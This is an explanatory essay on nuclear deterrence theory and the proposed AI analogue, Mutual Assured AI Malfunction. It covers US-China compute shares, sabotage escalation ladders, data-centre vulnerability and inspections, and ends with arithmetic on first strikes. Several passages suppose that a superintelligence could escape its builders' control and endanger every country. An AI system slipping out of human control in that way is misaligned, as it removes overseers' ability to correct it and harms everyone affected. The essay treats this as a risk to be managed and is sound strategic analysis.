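# Mutually Assured Destruction as a Model for AI Deterrence: the United States, China and States Without Frontier Compute

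## What made mutually assured destruction work between nuclear powers?

Mutually assured destruction (MAD) is a condition in which each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. Neither can win a nuclear war by starting one, and many strategists believe this kept the United States and the Soviet Union from attacking each other during the Cold War. Since 2025, some strategists have argued that threats to sabotage rival AI projects could similarly restrain the United States and China. Critics doubt the comparison, and it seems even harder to apply to a hostile state such as Iran or North Korea, which has no leading AI project to lose.

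### Punishment, denial and credibility

Deterrence means persuading another party not to act by making the act look too harmful to that party or unlikely to succeed. The political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two kinds. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm after the act, such as bombing an attacker's cities if it bombs the defender's. Deterrence by denial threatens to make the act fail, as a well-defended border does. In Snyder's (1961) *Deterrence and Defense*, a would-be attacker weighs the value of the objective, the chance of winning it, the harm from each response the defender might make, and the likelihood of each response.

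Roughly, an attack looks worthwhile when s × G is larger than p × C, where G is the value of the prize, s the chance of winning it, C the damage from retaliation and p the chance of retaliation. Denial lowers s, and punishment raises p or C. Nuclear weapons made C so large that even a small chance of retaliation could outweigh almost any prize.

Threats of punishment have a weakness, because carrying one out does the defender little good by the time it falls due. If Soviet troops had seized West Berlin, an American president would have had to risk New York to punish them, and Moscow might well have doubted that he would. Thomas Schelling, an economist whose *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966) shaped the field, saw that a threat can work without being certain. A state can start a confrontation that neither side fully controls, and the danger that it will escalate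 can persuade the other side to hold back. The small American garrison in Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but the deaths of its soldiers would have made it very hard for Washington to stay out.

Schelling added that a threat must come with a promise. "Stop or I shoot" works only if the person believes that stopping will prevent the shot. The opponent also has to understand what the threat covers. A U.S. Naval Institute essay (1964) treated the enemy's understanding as part of deterrence, along with the ability to retaliate.

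### Why survival matters more than numbers

A nuclear arsenal deters an enemy only if it can survive that enemy's first strike. Albert Wohlstetter, who worked at RAND, a think tank that advised the US Air Force, made this argument against the complacency of the time in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). The journalist Richard Rovere had supposed that ten American bombs would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand. Wohlstetter replied that even if ten bombers were spread over ten bases, each in a shelter that could survive anything except being inside a bomb's crater, each bomber would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of surviving an attack with ten thousand bombs.

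What deters is second-strike capability: nuclear forces that would survive an enemy's first strike in sufficient number to retaliate. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for such a force:

- it must run safely and affordably in peacetime;
- it must survive the attack;
- its commanders must be able to decide to retaliate and get the order out;
- it must reach enemy territory with enough fuel;
- it must get past air defences;
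- it must destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated.

The attacker can study all six and exploit whichever looks weakest. Submarines that hide at sea for months became the best way for a nuclear force to survive an attack.

Survivable forces also calm a crisis. Schelling described a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", in which two governments that both prefer peace still go to war because each suspects the other is about to attack. If a government expects 20 million deaths if it strikes first, and 100 million if it waits and the rival strikes, then striking first looks better once it puts the chance of a rival attack above 20 per cent. But if both forces can survive an attack, striking first saves almost nobody, so even a badly frightened government has little reason to do it. Strategists call this first-strike stability. Oddly, it makes missiles that can hit only cities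 more reassuring than missiles accurate enough to hit other missiles.

A stable nuclear balance may make smaller wars more likely, a problem known as the stability-instability paradox. Snyder pointed out in a 1965 essay, *The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror*, that if neither side will start a nuclear war, each may feel freer to start a small one. The political scientist Robert Jervis restated the paradox in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984) but doubted that it gives leaders much freedom, since nobody can be sure a small war will stay small. The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 gives some support to both views. Nuclear weapons did not prevent the fighting, though it ended within days. Perry World House, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that it escalated quickly to Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan.

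### From monopoly to mutual vulnerability

In 1945 only the United States had the bomb. A year later, the strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that armed forces, which had existed to win wars, must now exist to avert them. The Modern War Institute at West Point quotes him in an essay on AI and nuclear deterrence.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a leading campaigner for disarmament, argued between 1945 and 1948 that the United States should use its temporary monopoly on atomic weapons to press the Soviet Union into accepting international control of them, and should risk war if Moscow refused. He reasoned that a war before the Soviets had the bomb would be terrible, but a war afterwards would be far worse. He thought the threat alone would probably be enough, but his argument still supported preventive attack, meaning an attack to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later, as opposed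 to pre-empting an imminent attack.

The United States never took the advice to attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. The United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948, and the Soviet army could have responded by overrunning Western Europe. Many American officials also found an unprovoked attack repugnant. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in Kazakhstan in August 1949 without announcing it. Over the following days and weeks, British and American weather aircraft fitted with paper filters collected radioactive samples. According to the Modern War Institute, some senior officials in Washington still doubted that the American monopoly was over until they saw further intelligence.

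In 1963 and 1964 the Kennedy and Johnson administrations also studied ways of stopping the Chinese bomb by force, from air strikes to sabotage teams. Kennedy had an envoy, Averell Harriman, sound out the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev about acting against the programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. A 1964 State Department study concluded that bombing might miss important sites and would at best delay the programme, and that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance enough to justify the risks of an attack. China tested its first bomb that October.

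By then American planners were losing faith that the country could survive a nuclear war in tolerable shape. Glenn Kent, an Air Force general, spent most of a year examining every programme that might limit the damage from a Soviet attack, including interceptors, warning systems and fallout shelters. He concluded, according to his book *Thinking About America's Defense*, that the Soviets could overwhelm any such investment with a larger attack, and do it more cheaply. Policy shifted towards guaranteeing a second strike. By 1968 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had defined "assured destruction" as the ability to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry after suffering a surprise attack. Donald Brennan, a strategist who thought the policy was crazy, added the word "mutual" to form the acronym MAD.

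The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 made this vulnerability a legal obligation by barring the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. Each could have two local defense sites with up to 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 protocol cut that to one site. Each country used its own satellites to check that the other was complying, and both had promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

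A ban on missile defence supports deterrence because even a thin shield, useless against a full-scale attack, could stop the few missiles that survive a first strike. Suppose a first strike destroys 95 of an enemy's 100 missiles. Without a shield, the attacker is hit by the remaining five and loses cities. With a shield that can stop five missiles, the attacker can avoid retaliation, which makes a first strike tempting. Both governments deliberately left their own populations exposed because the alternative looked worse.

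It is hard to tell how much MAD helped prevent nuclear war, since nobody can rerun the Cold War without it. Luck also helped. The United States and the Soviet Union came very close to war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged on thin evidence that it was a false alarm.

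### A checklist of conditions

Where MAD did hold the peace, it rested on five conditions.

1. The forbidden act is visible. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and even a secret test leaves radioactive dust for aircraft to collect. The line between attacking and not attacking was never in much doubt.
2. Retaliation is survivable. Submarines, hardened silos and mobile launchers meant that no first strike could be sure of destroying everything.
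3. The victim knows the attacker. Few states had long-range missiles, and radar and satellites could trace a launch to its origin.
4. The threat is credible. The victim has the means and plausibly the will to retaliate, and the opponent believes that holding back will bring safety. For an attack on the homeland this was easy to believe. For an attack on an ally it took garrisons, treaties and decades of argument.
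5. Nobody gains by striking first. The side that shoots first suffers about as badly as the side that waits, so fear alone gives no reason to shoot.

### How far MAD describes the United States and China

China has far fewer nuclear warheads than the United States. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620. The Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. Breaking Defense (2025) put the American total at 5,177 and the Russian total at 5,459 in 2025, including retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

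By Wohlstetter's standard, what matters is how many weapons would survive a first strike and reach their targets. Kristensen and colleagues count 475 Chinese launchers for missiles that can reach the continental United States, although they think only some of them hold missiles. China stores nearly all its warheads apart from the launchers, but they think even a large nuclear power striking first could not stop some of the missiles from being fired in reply. An attack would probably follow a period of rising tension, which would leave time to fit the warheads, and China hides launchers in tunnels across vast mountain areas. A handful of warheads on American cities would fall well short of McNamara's assured destruction, but it is hard to name a gain that would be worth the damage.

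Deterrence between the United States and China has weaknesses. American intelligence found corruption in the Chinese rocket force so bad that some silo lids would not open properly, and Xi Jinping has since purged the force's leadership. China is also building early-warning satellites and practising how to launch its missiles before incoming ones land, which protects its forces but leaves less time to catch a false alarm. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, but Chinese officials have said in private that a conventional attack on their nuclear forces could be an exception.

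Jervis often said that MAD is a fact, not a policy, because two states with survivable arsenals are vulnerable to each other whether or not they admit it. According to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, American governments have traditionally rejected Chinese requests to recognise mutual vulnerability, though Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, "came close" to recognising it in August 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) relays a news report that Colby wants the current review of nuclear strategy to put less weight on damage limitation, the requirement to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they can retaliate. That change would be a step towards accepting mutual vulnerability with China.

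Other American policies point the opposite way. The administration's 2026 National Defense Strategy, quoted in CSIS's *Trump's New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control*, declares that the country will never be "left vulnerable to nuclear blackmail". The administration is also pursuing Golden Dome, a missile shield that Donald Trump announced in January 2025. War on the Rocks' *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* argues that the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002 gave Russia and China a strong reason to build weapons that evade defences. It argues that Golden Dome will have the same effect even if it never works, because rivals must plan for what it might become.

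In August, Under Secretary Colby said he feared a surprise mass attack on the United States less than a regional war that turns nuclear and spreads (Gulf News, *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war*). His concern is close to Snyder's paradox, and Taiwan is the obvious place for such a war.

New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and never covered China. Perry World House lists the war in Ukraine and concern in Washington about the Chinese nuclear build-up among the obstacles to extending it. So the United States and China have something like MAD in practice, though it is lopsided and unacknowledged, and no treaty between them limits either arsenal.

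### Training, weights and frontier compute

The AI models discussed here are very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights. A computer gives the model a piece of text, has it predict the next token (a word or part of a word), measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, then repeats this across trillions of tokens. Later rounds of training reward the model for solving problems or completing tasks.

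A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for every token. An illustrative model with one trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens would then need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The Nvidia H100, a chip that analysts use as a unit of measurement, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 100,000 of them would take about five weeks. Developers need more chips for the experiments they run before training.

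Running a finished model, called inference, takes much less computation than training it, about two operations per weight for each token. At one byte per weight, the same model takes up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive or in the memory of thirteen H100s. But running millions of copies, to serve customers or work as automated researchers, again takes whole data centres.

Unlike data centres, weights can be stolen or copied. Open weights are those a developer publishes for anyone to download. Frontier compute means the advanced chips and data centres needed to train and run the most capable models. A state without it can still run models developed by others.

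Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks, while superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Most of the strategic argument is about superintelligence. Since September 2026 the US government has also used "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general.

### Who has the compute

The best current figures come from the research group Epoch AI, which uses customs records and production data to track where AI chips go. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 per cent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The gap is widening, with the American share of new compute reaching 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China's share is higher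 by number of chips, at about 18 per cent, but many of its chips are weaker models.

Other estimates differ mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while five American firms owned more than 70 per cent. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad, both of which are significant. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute in China, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

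The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China can draw on the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in 2026, about a million of them in foreign data centres, and that the total should reach 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The same study puts the US advantage in training compute at roughly sixteenfold. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), Dan Wang puts the overall advantage at about seven to one, which is what Epoch AI's national shares imply. The US lead in the models themselves is much smaller, at six to nine months by Wang's estimate.

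China will struggle to close the hardware gap with its own chips. One Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of the chips in the world's AI data centres, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and American export controls restrict what China may buy. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter is doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

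## How would threats of sabotage deter a bid for superintelligence?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, introduced an AI counterpart to MAD called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data, at the time. Under MAIM, rivals would sabotage any AI project that seemed about to give one state dominance, and the expectation of sabotage should deter states from trying. MAIM is the part of the paper meant for great powers. Other parts cover ways to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other "rogue actors", and ways to strengthen the American economy and chip industry.

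### From a lead in AI to a threat of sabotage

The argument starts with what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an "intelligence recursion", fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors with little or no human help. In a Lawfare podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), Hendrycks imagined a company with about 200 researchers suddenly gaining 100,000 artificial ones, each working 100 times as fast as a person. On paper, that is 50,000 times the original workforce. Progress would speed up by much less, because the artificial researchers would need chips to run their experiments, but it could still be very fast. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages may already be visible, given how much AI engineering now depends on AI coding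 agents.

The first state to go through a recursion might turn a lead of a few months into a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could impose its will on every rival. Hendrycks's examples include AI that finds hidden nuclear submarines and AI that designs a working missile shield. Either would threaten the second-strike forces on which MAD depends. Rivals would have reason to threaten sabotage if they found this risk intolerable, even if they were unsure that such inventions are possible.

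If the builder of a superintelligence keeps control of it, the builder can use it against rivals. If the builder loses control, the system may endanger every country, including the one that built it. A rival therefore has reason to stop the project without knowing which will happen. For example, a Chinese official who expects Washington to control a superintelligence and one who expects nobody to control it should both want to stop an American project.

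Promises from the state building superintelligence would do little to reassure its rivals, because nobody could hold it to them once it had a decisive advantage. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the original paper, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that US superintelligence was for peaceful purposes.

The argument is that rivals will disable a superintelligence project before it is finished. A state considering such a project can foresee this, and should conclude that it would spend a fortune on something it will never get to use.

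Even if the builder keeps control of its AI, its lead may be too small to matter. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, suggest that dominance may not come from any single step in capability. A state at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but gain little over one at level 29. Rivals that can stay close behind, for instance by stealing model weights, have less reason to attack.

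In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three claims and gives each a rough probability. Delaney assumes that the United States is building superintelligence and China is the potential saboteur, though the roles could be reversed.

- China expects an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (about 70 per cent).
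- If so, China carries out sabotage that sets American AI back by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
- If both hold, the United States backs down and does not risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent. The figures are personal judgements, but they illustrate how claims that are each fairly likely can be unlikely to all be true. Delaney also notes that the third claim affects the second, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard.

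### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a ladder of increasingly hostile acts, which they call "maiming attacks" once they go beyond spying.

1. Espionage. Intelligence agencies find out what a rival is building and how far it has got.
2. Covert sabotage. Insiders or hackers quietly damage the project, so that its owners may put the trouble down to ordinary faults. The paper's comparison is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.
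3. Overt cyberattack. The attacker disrupts a data centre, or the services it depends on, in a way that the owner cannot miss.
4. Kinetic attack. Missiles, drones or other physical weapons hit the data centre itself.
5. Broader hostilities. The attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI, and the dispute becomes an ordinary military confrontation.

The paper argues that kinetic attacks would probably be unnecessary, and that states should improve their cyber capabilities so that they never have to consider missiles. Delaney's list of escalating steps extends to nuclear attacks on AI infrastructure, though Delaney thinks each step is much less likely than the one below it.

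A government that starts low on the escalation ladder can show how worried it is before it does anything irreversible, which gives the other side time to negotiate. Covert sabotage is a poor way to send that message. If the owners mistake the damage for a software fault, they lose some months but learn nothing about the risk of continuing, so they won't be deterred unless they already suspect that rivals are prepared to sabotage the project.

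### Why the authors think data centres cannot be protected

A threat of sabotage deters a rival only to the extent that the sabotage is likely to succeed. The data centres used to train frontier models are large, hot and easy to see from space. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al.) notes that no defence can reliably protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, which fly very fast and can manoeuvre in flight.

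A state could try to bury its data centres. The paper estimates that building underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. It would be hard to cool so much equipment underground and to replace the chips when better ones came out. Rivals would have years to sabotage the site during construction, or to threaten something else the builder values. An underground site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

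Information is no easier to protect. In July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reported a general belief that AI companies were at level two or three on a five-level security scale. Level five means withstanding a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Hendrycks told podcast host Frazier that American AI was "basically an open book" to China. In his view, fixing this would mean removing Chinese nationals, who make up more than a tenth of the top researchers at the leading American companies, and requiring everyone else to get security clearance. He thought losing that talent would harm the United States more than the secrecy would help it.

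Hendrycks and Khoja also think powerful states could block the chip supply chain for months or years. They point out that every defence takes time and money away from the race. A state that stops to fortify its project may lose its lead.

This claim depends on cost and timing, and both could change. Delaney mentions distributed training, which spreads the work over many sites, as one way for a project to survive attack. A determined government could also spend the hundreds of billions of dollars in the paper's estimate for going underground. That amount is no longer beyond the industry's means, since the four biggest American cloud companies together spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The years of delay may be a stronger obstacle than the cost.

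### A default that needs no treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls MAIM the default condition on the grounds that AI projects are easy to sabotage and great powers have a strong motive to sabotage any that threaten their survival. The paper says that no agreement is needed and states need only recognise their situation, much as the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other's missiles before the ABM Treaty acknowledged it.

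But a vulnerability deters a state only if its leaders believe a rival might exploit it. In the March 2025 interview, Hendrycks conceded that China was not yet talking in these terms. He was describing where the world "might be at later", once more officials took the prospect of superintelligence seriously. It seems that in 2025 the vulnerability already existed, but the shared understanding that would make it a deterrent did not.

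Hendrycks and Khoja later distinguished weaker from stronger forms of MAIM. The minimal form needs no new treaty, because states can spy and threaten on their own. The more stable forms include verification and enforcement, which are hard to imagine without some agreement.

### Measures to keep the standoff stable

Cold War governments came to see that deterrence needed looking after, and the proposals for MAIM follow several of their methods.

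Each government would first make its escalation ladder clear, so that its rivals know which projects would provoke it and roughly how it would respond. A limited cyberattack on one AI project could look like the start of a general war, but the victim is less likely to overreact if both sides already understand what such an attack means. Clear ladders also require fairly rational decision-makers, which is one reason *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes keeping AI chips away from terrorists and the states it considers reckless.

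States would also build large data centres in remote places. Nuclear strategists called the equivalent idea city avoidance, in which each side aims at military targets and spares the other's population. A strike on a data centre in a desert would kill fewer people than a strike on one in a suburb. Hendrycks told Frazier that remote siting matters even for cyberattacks, because a power plant that supplies a data centre may also supply a city. Delaney adds that a remote site should also be well away from military bases and other critical infrastructure. This is probably the easiest of the measures to adopt, since a country can do it alone and gives up little security by doing so. However, remote siting deliberately gives an attacker less reason to hold back, which a country that doubts the rest of the scheme might not like.

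The oddest proposal is that states should avoid hardening their AI projects against sabotage. It follows the logic of the ABM Treaty, under which each superpower left its own cities exposed. If one country began fortifying a huge data centre, its rivals might conclude that it was preparing a bid for dominance and attack before the work was finished. Even a rumour of fortification could have this effect, so the proposal includes formal understandings against it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects could resist hackers and spies but not missiles, MAIM would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone and become dangerously unstable.

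This is hard to reconcile with another part of the strategy. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, which summarises the paper, says that developers should guard model weights like classified intelligence to keep them from terrorists. The two aims are compatible only if security can stop a terrorist group while still letting a superpower's spies in. Delaney lists the same compromise, stopping short of the fifth security level, among the policies that would suit a supporter of MAIM. Companies would struggle to aim for that middle ground, particularly as AI gives criminals better hacking tools.

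Two RAND publications draw the opposite lesson from the Cold War. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, so that attacks on it achieve less. Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Hendrycks and his co-authors treat a data centre like a city under the ABM Treaty, which should stay exposed, while the RAND proposals treat it more like a missile silo, which should be protected. The better comparison depends on what the data centre is doing. Rivals would see one that is close to producing a superintelligence as a weapon they cannot allow, but most data centres serve ordinary customers.

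Inspections would help states tell a bid for superintelligence from ordinary uses of AI. A state that relied only on spies might attack a data centre that was merely running chatbots. The threat of sabotage gives a state some leverage to ask for an inspection, and the owner has a reason to agree, since an inspection is better than an attack. The paper compares this to the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, which let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to check on military forces. The treaty also shows that such arrangements can fail, since the United States left it in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

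An inspector who can see enough of a rival's work to judge whether it is dangerous can probably also see enough to copy it. The paper suggests having an AI system do the inspecting, though it calls the idea speculative. The verifier would examine code and activity on the site and report only whether the facility was keeping to agreed limits. Unlike a human inspector, it could be erased after each visit. Each government would have to be satisfied that the other had not tampered with the shared verifier, which would also need to recognise dangerous research even when the facility's owners were trying to hide it.

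Governments could go further by agreeing in advance on joint off-switches, which would let an alarmed state halt a project without hackers or missiles. This would make the threat of disruption much more reliable and much less violent. But off-switches at declared data centres would not stop work at hidden ones, and a government would have to trust its rival not to use the switch in a trade dispute or at the start of a war over Taiwan.

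### How MAIM differs from MAD

Hendrycks told Frazier that he chose the acronym largely to allude to MAD, and that the two differ in many ways. The table lists the main differences.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What it deters | A nuclear attack | A bid for superintelligence that could bring dominance |
| When the blow falls | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the blow destroys | The attacker's cities, industry and people | The project, including its models or data centres |
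| What a state must see | Missiles or nuclear explosions | How far a rival's research has got |
| What survives | Enough nuclear forces to retaliate, but perhaps little of either society | Both societies, and the people and knowledge needed to try again |

MAD deters by threatening punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM deters mainly by denial, convincing a state that a rival would sabotage its project before it succeeded. Punishment plays a role only at the highest level of escalation, when the rival threatens other things the state values.

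A threat of sabotage is in one way easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation. Sabotaging a dangerous project removes the danger, so the saboteur has a selfish reason to follow through. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM does not require the builder to know who attacked it, because a builder who expects the project to fail has reason to abandon it, whoever is responsible.

MAIM's drawback is that the saboteur must strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja call this pre-emption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. By the usual definition it is a preventive attack, since the builder of an unfinished AI system is not about to attack anyone. MAD became stable because neither side could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, a state that waits too long may lose everything, and the scheme depends on its willingness to strike early. MAIM also requires AI projects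 to be vulnerable to attack, whereas MAD requires weapons that can survive one.

Denial also deters less when the prize is very large. As in the nuclear case, let s be the chance that the project succeeds, G the value of success and K the cost of trying. Without punishment, a bid looks worthwhile whenever s × G is larger than K. If a government thinks superintelligence is worth 50 times what the project costs, sabotage would have to push the chance of success below 2 per cent to deter it. If it thinks superintelligence is worth 500 times the cost, the threshold falls to 0.2 per cent.

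Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, and similarly David Abecassis, argue that a state may as well try, since it loses its project whether it gives it up or suffers sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race, because that state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. If it also ignored warnings and refused inspections, its rivals would have clear evidence of its intentions and could justify stronger measures. Tying the threat to the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, might also push the builder towards safer ones. These answers are reasonable, but they rely on delay and the prospect of punishment. The simpler argument, that nobody will try because everyone expects to fail, holds only if sabotage is very reliable or if the builder also fears losing control of what it builds.

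### Prediction or recommendation?

Some of the disagreement over MAIM comes from confusing a prediction with a recommendation. Delaney uses "descriptive MAIM" for the prediction that threats of sabotage will stop a state from building superintelligence on its own, and "normative MAIM" for the view that governments should help create this standoff because it is the safest path available. The original paper defends both.

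*Superintelligence Strategy* calls MAIM the default already and says in a question-and-answer section that it is not advocating attacks. In the same week, however, Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that they expected MAIM to "become the default regime". They added that the United States "must make clear" that a rival's destabilising project would provoke retaliation, and should expand its capacity for cyberattack. They were therefore recommending that it threaten attacks, even if not that it carry them out. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, interprets *Superintelligence Strategy* as a proposal for a deterrence regime.

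The distinction matters because the two claims need different evidence. If great powers will sabotage each other's projects anyway, then clearer escalation ladders and remote data centres can only reduce the harm, and it makes little sense to blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race. Hendrycks and Khoja defend MAIM on these grounds. But if governments would otherwise leave each other's data centres alone, then encouraging them to make threats creates a new risk. One can also accept the prediction and reject the advice. Delaney points out that somebody who thinks nuclear war is the worst outcome might want to avoid these threats altogether, while somebody who thinks AI will be very hard to control without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one.

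### The strategies the authors reject

Hendrycks and his co-authors present MAIM as an alternative to two better-known plans (they also dismiss the idea of leaving AI developers entirely alone).

In a voluntary moratorium, countries would agree to stop developing AI, either at once or when tests showed that a model had a dangerous ability such as advanced hacking. *Superintelligence Strategy* objects that armed forces want exactly those abilities. Without a way to check, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret, and would continue too. The same problem came up in September 2026, when the head of Anthropic, a leading American AI company, called for "pacing the frontier", a voluntary slowdown to give regulators time to catch up. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Andreas Kluth compared the companies and the two governments to players in a prisoner's dilemma. All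 would be safer if they slowed down together, but each has to assume the others might cheat.

Hendrycks and Khoja object to the word "voluntary". MAIM is also supposed to postpone superintelligence, and they think a pause could work if states could detect and stop violations. According to MIRI, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders, combined the two ideas in 2023 when he called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Yudkowsky wanted force to back up a treaty, whereas MAIM starts with the threat of sabotage, in the hope that agreements will follow.

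The second plan is an American "Manhattan Project", after the secret programme that built the atomic bomb. The United States would gather its best researchers and a vast number of chips, reach superintelligence first and then dictate terms to everyone else. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended such a programme to build AGI, as Rendall and his co-authors note. Hendrycks and his co-authors think it would provoke attacks that could destroy it. The original project could stay secret in the desert, but satellites would spot a modern one, and rivals would notice if hundreds of leading researchers disappeared. The plan assumes that China would not act while the United States prepared to dominate it.

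An executive order of November 2025 set up the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up scientific research with AI, and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*. The programme is not a secret attempt to build superintelligence, but Rendall et al. quote Donald Trump's declaration in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A Chinese planner who took that statement literally would have some reason to consider sabotage.

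### How the standoff is supposed to end

MAIM is meant to be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it can hold for "some years", until states have a form of deterrence they can verify. Meanwhile, countries would keep competing, but in areas such as robotics, chips and drones, where a lead is less likely to threaten a rival's survival.

In the paper's conclusion, ordinary AI makes countries richer during this period, and growing trade gives their leaders more to lose from a conflict. Relations between the great powers improve, and they then carry out an intelligence recursion slowly, with several governments supervising it, a low tolerance for risk and an agreement on how to share the benefits. The paper therefore proposes to stop any one state from building superintelligence alone and in a hurry, but not to forbid it permanently.

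They say little about how to get from the standoff to the joint project. Delaney thinks a great deal depends on verification, because a state that cannot confirm its rivals' restraint will be tempted to make a secret bid for superintelligence before they do. Researchers also need to use the delay to learn how to control a superintelligence. Otherwise, a joint project could lose control of one just as a national project could.

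## Would a large lead in AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

The argument for sabotage assumes that a rival's superintelligence would threaten even a country with nuclear weapons. If the United States builds one first but China can still destroy American cities, China is in little danger of conquest and has much less reason to attack American data centres. An article in Lawfare argues that who develops AGI first matters less than whether AGI breaks nuclear deterrence.

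In an interview with the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, former White House technology official Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment think tank described three ways to defeat a second strike. A state could destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them, which strategists call a "splendid" first strike. It could also disable the systems that carry the order to retaliate, or shoot down the missiles that the enemy fires back. An attacker would probably try all three together.

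### How good a first strike would have to be

Suppose a country has 300 launchers with one warhead each, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying any one of them. On average, three would survive. The chance of destroying all 300 is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. To have an even chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.8 per cent chance against each launcher. These odds hold only if each failure is independent, but a single mistake about decoys or tunnels could spare dozens of launchers at once.

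If missile defence stops nine in ten of the surviving missiles, the chance that none gets through rises sharply, to about 74 per cent, but there is still roughly a one-in-four chance of losing at least one city.

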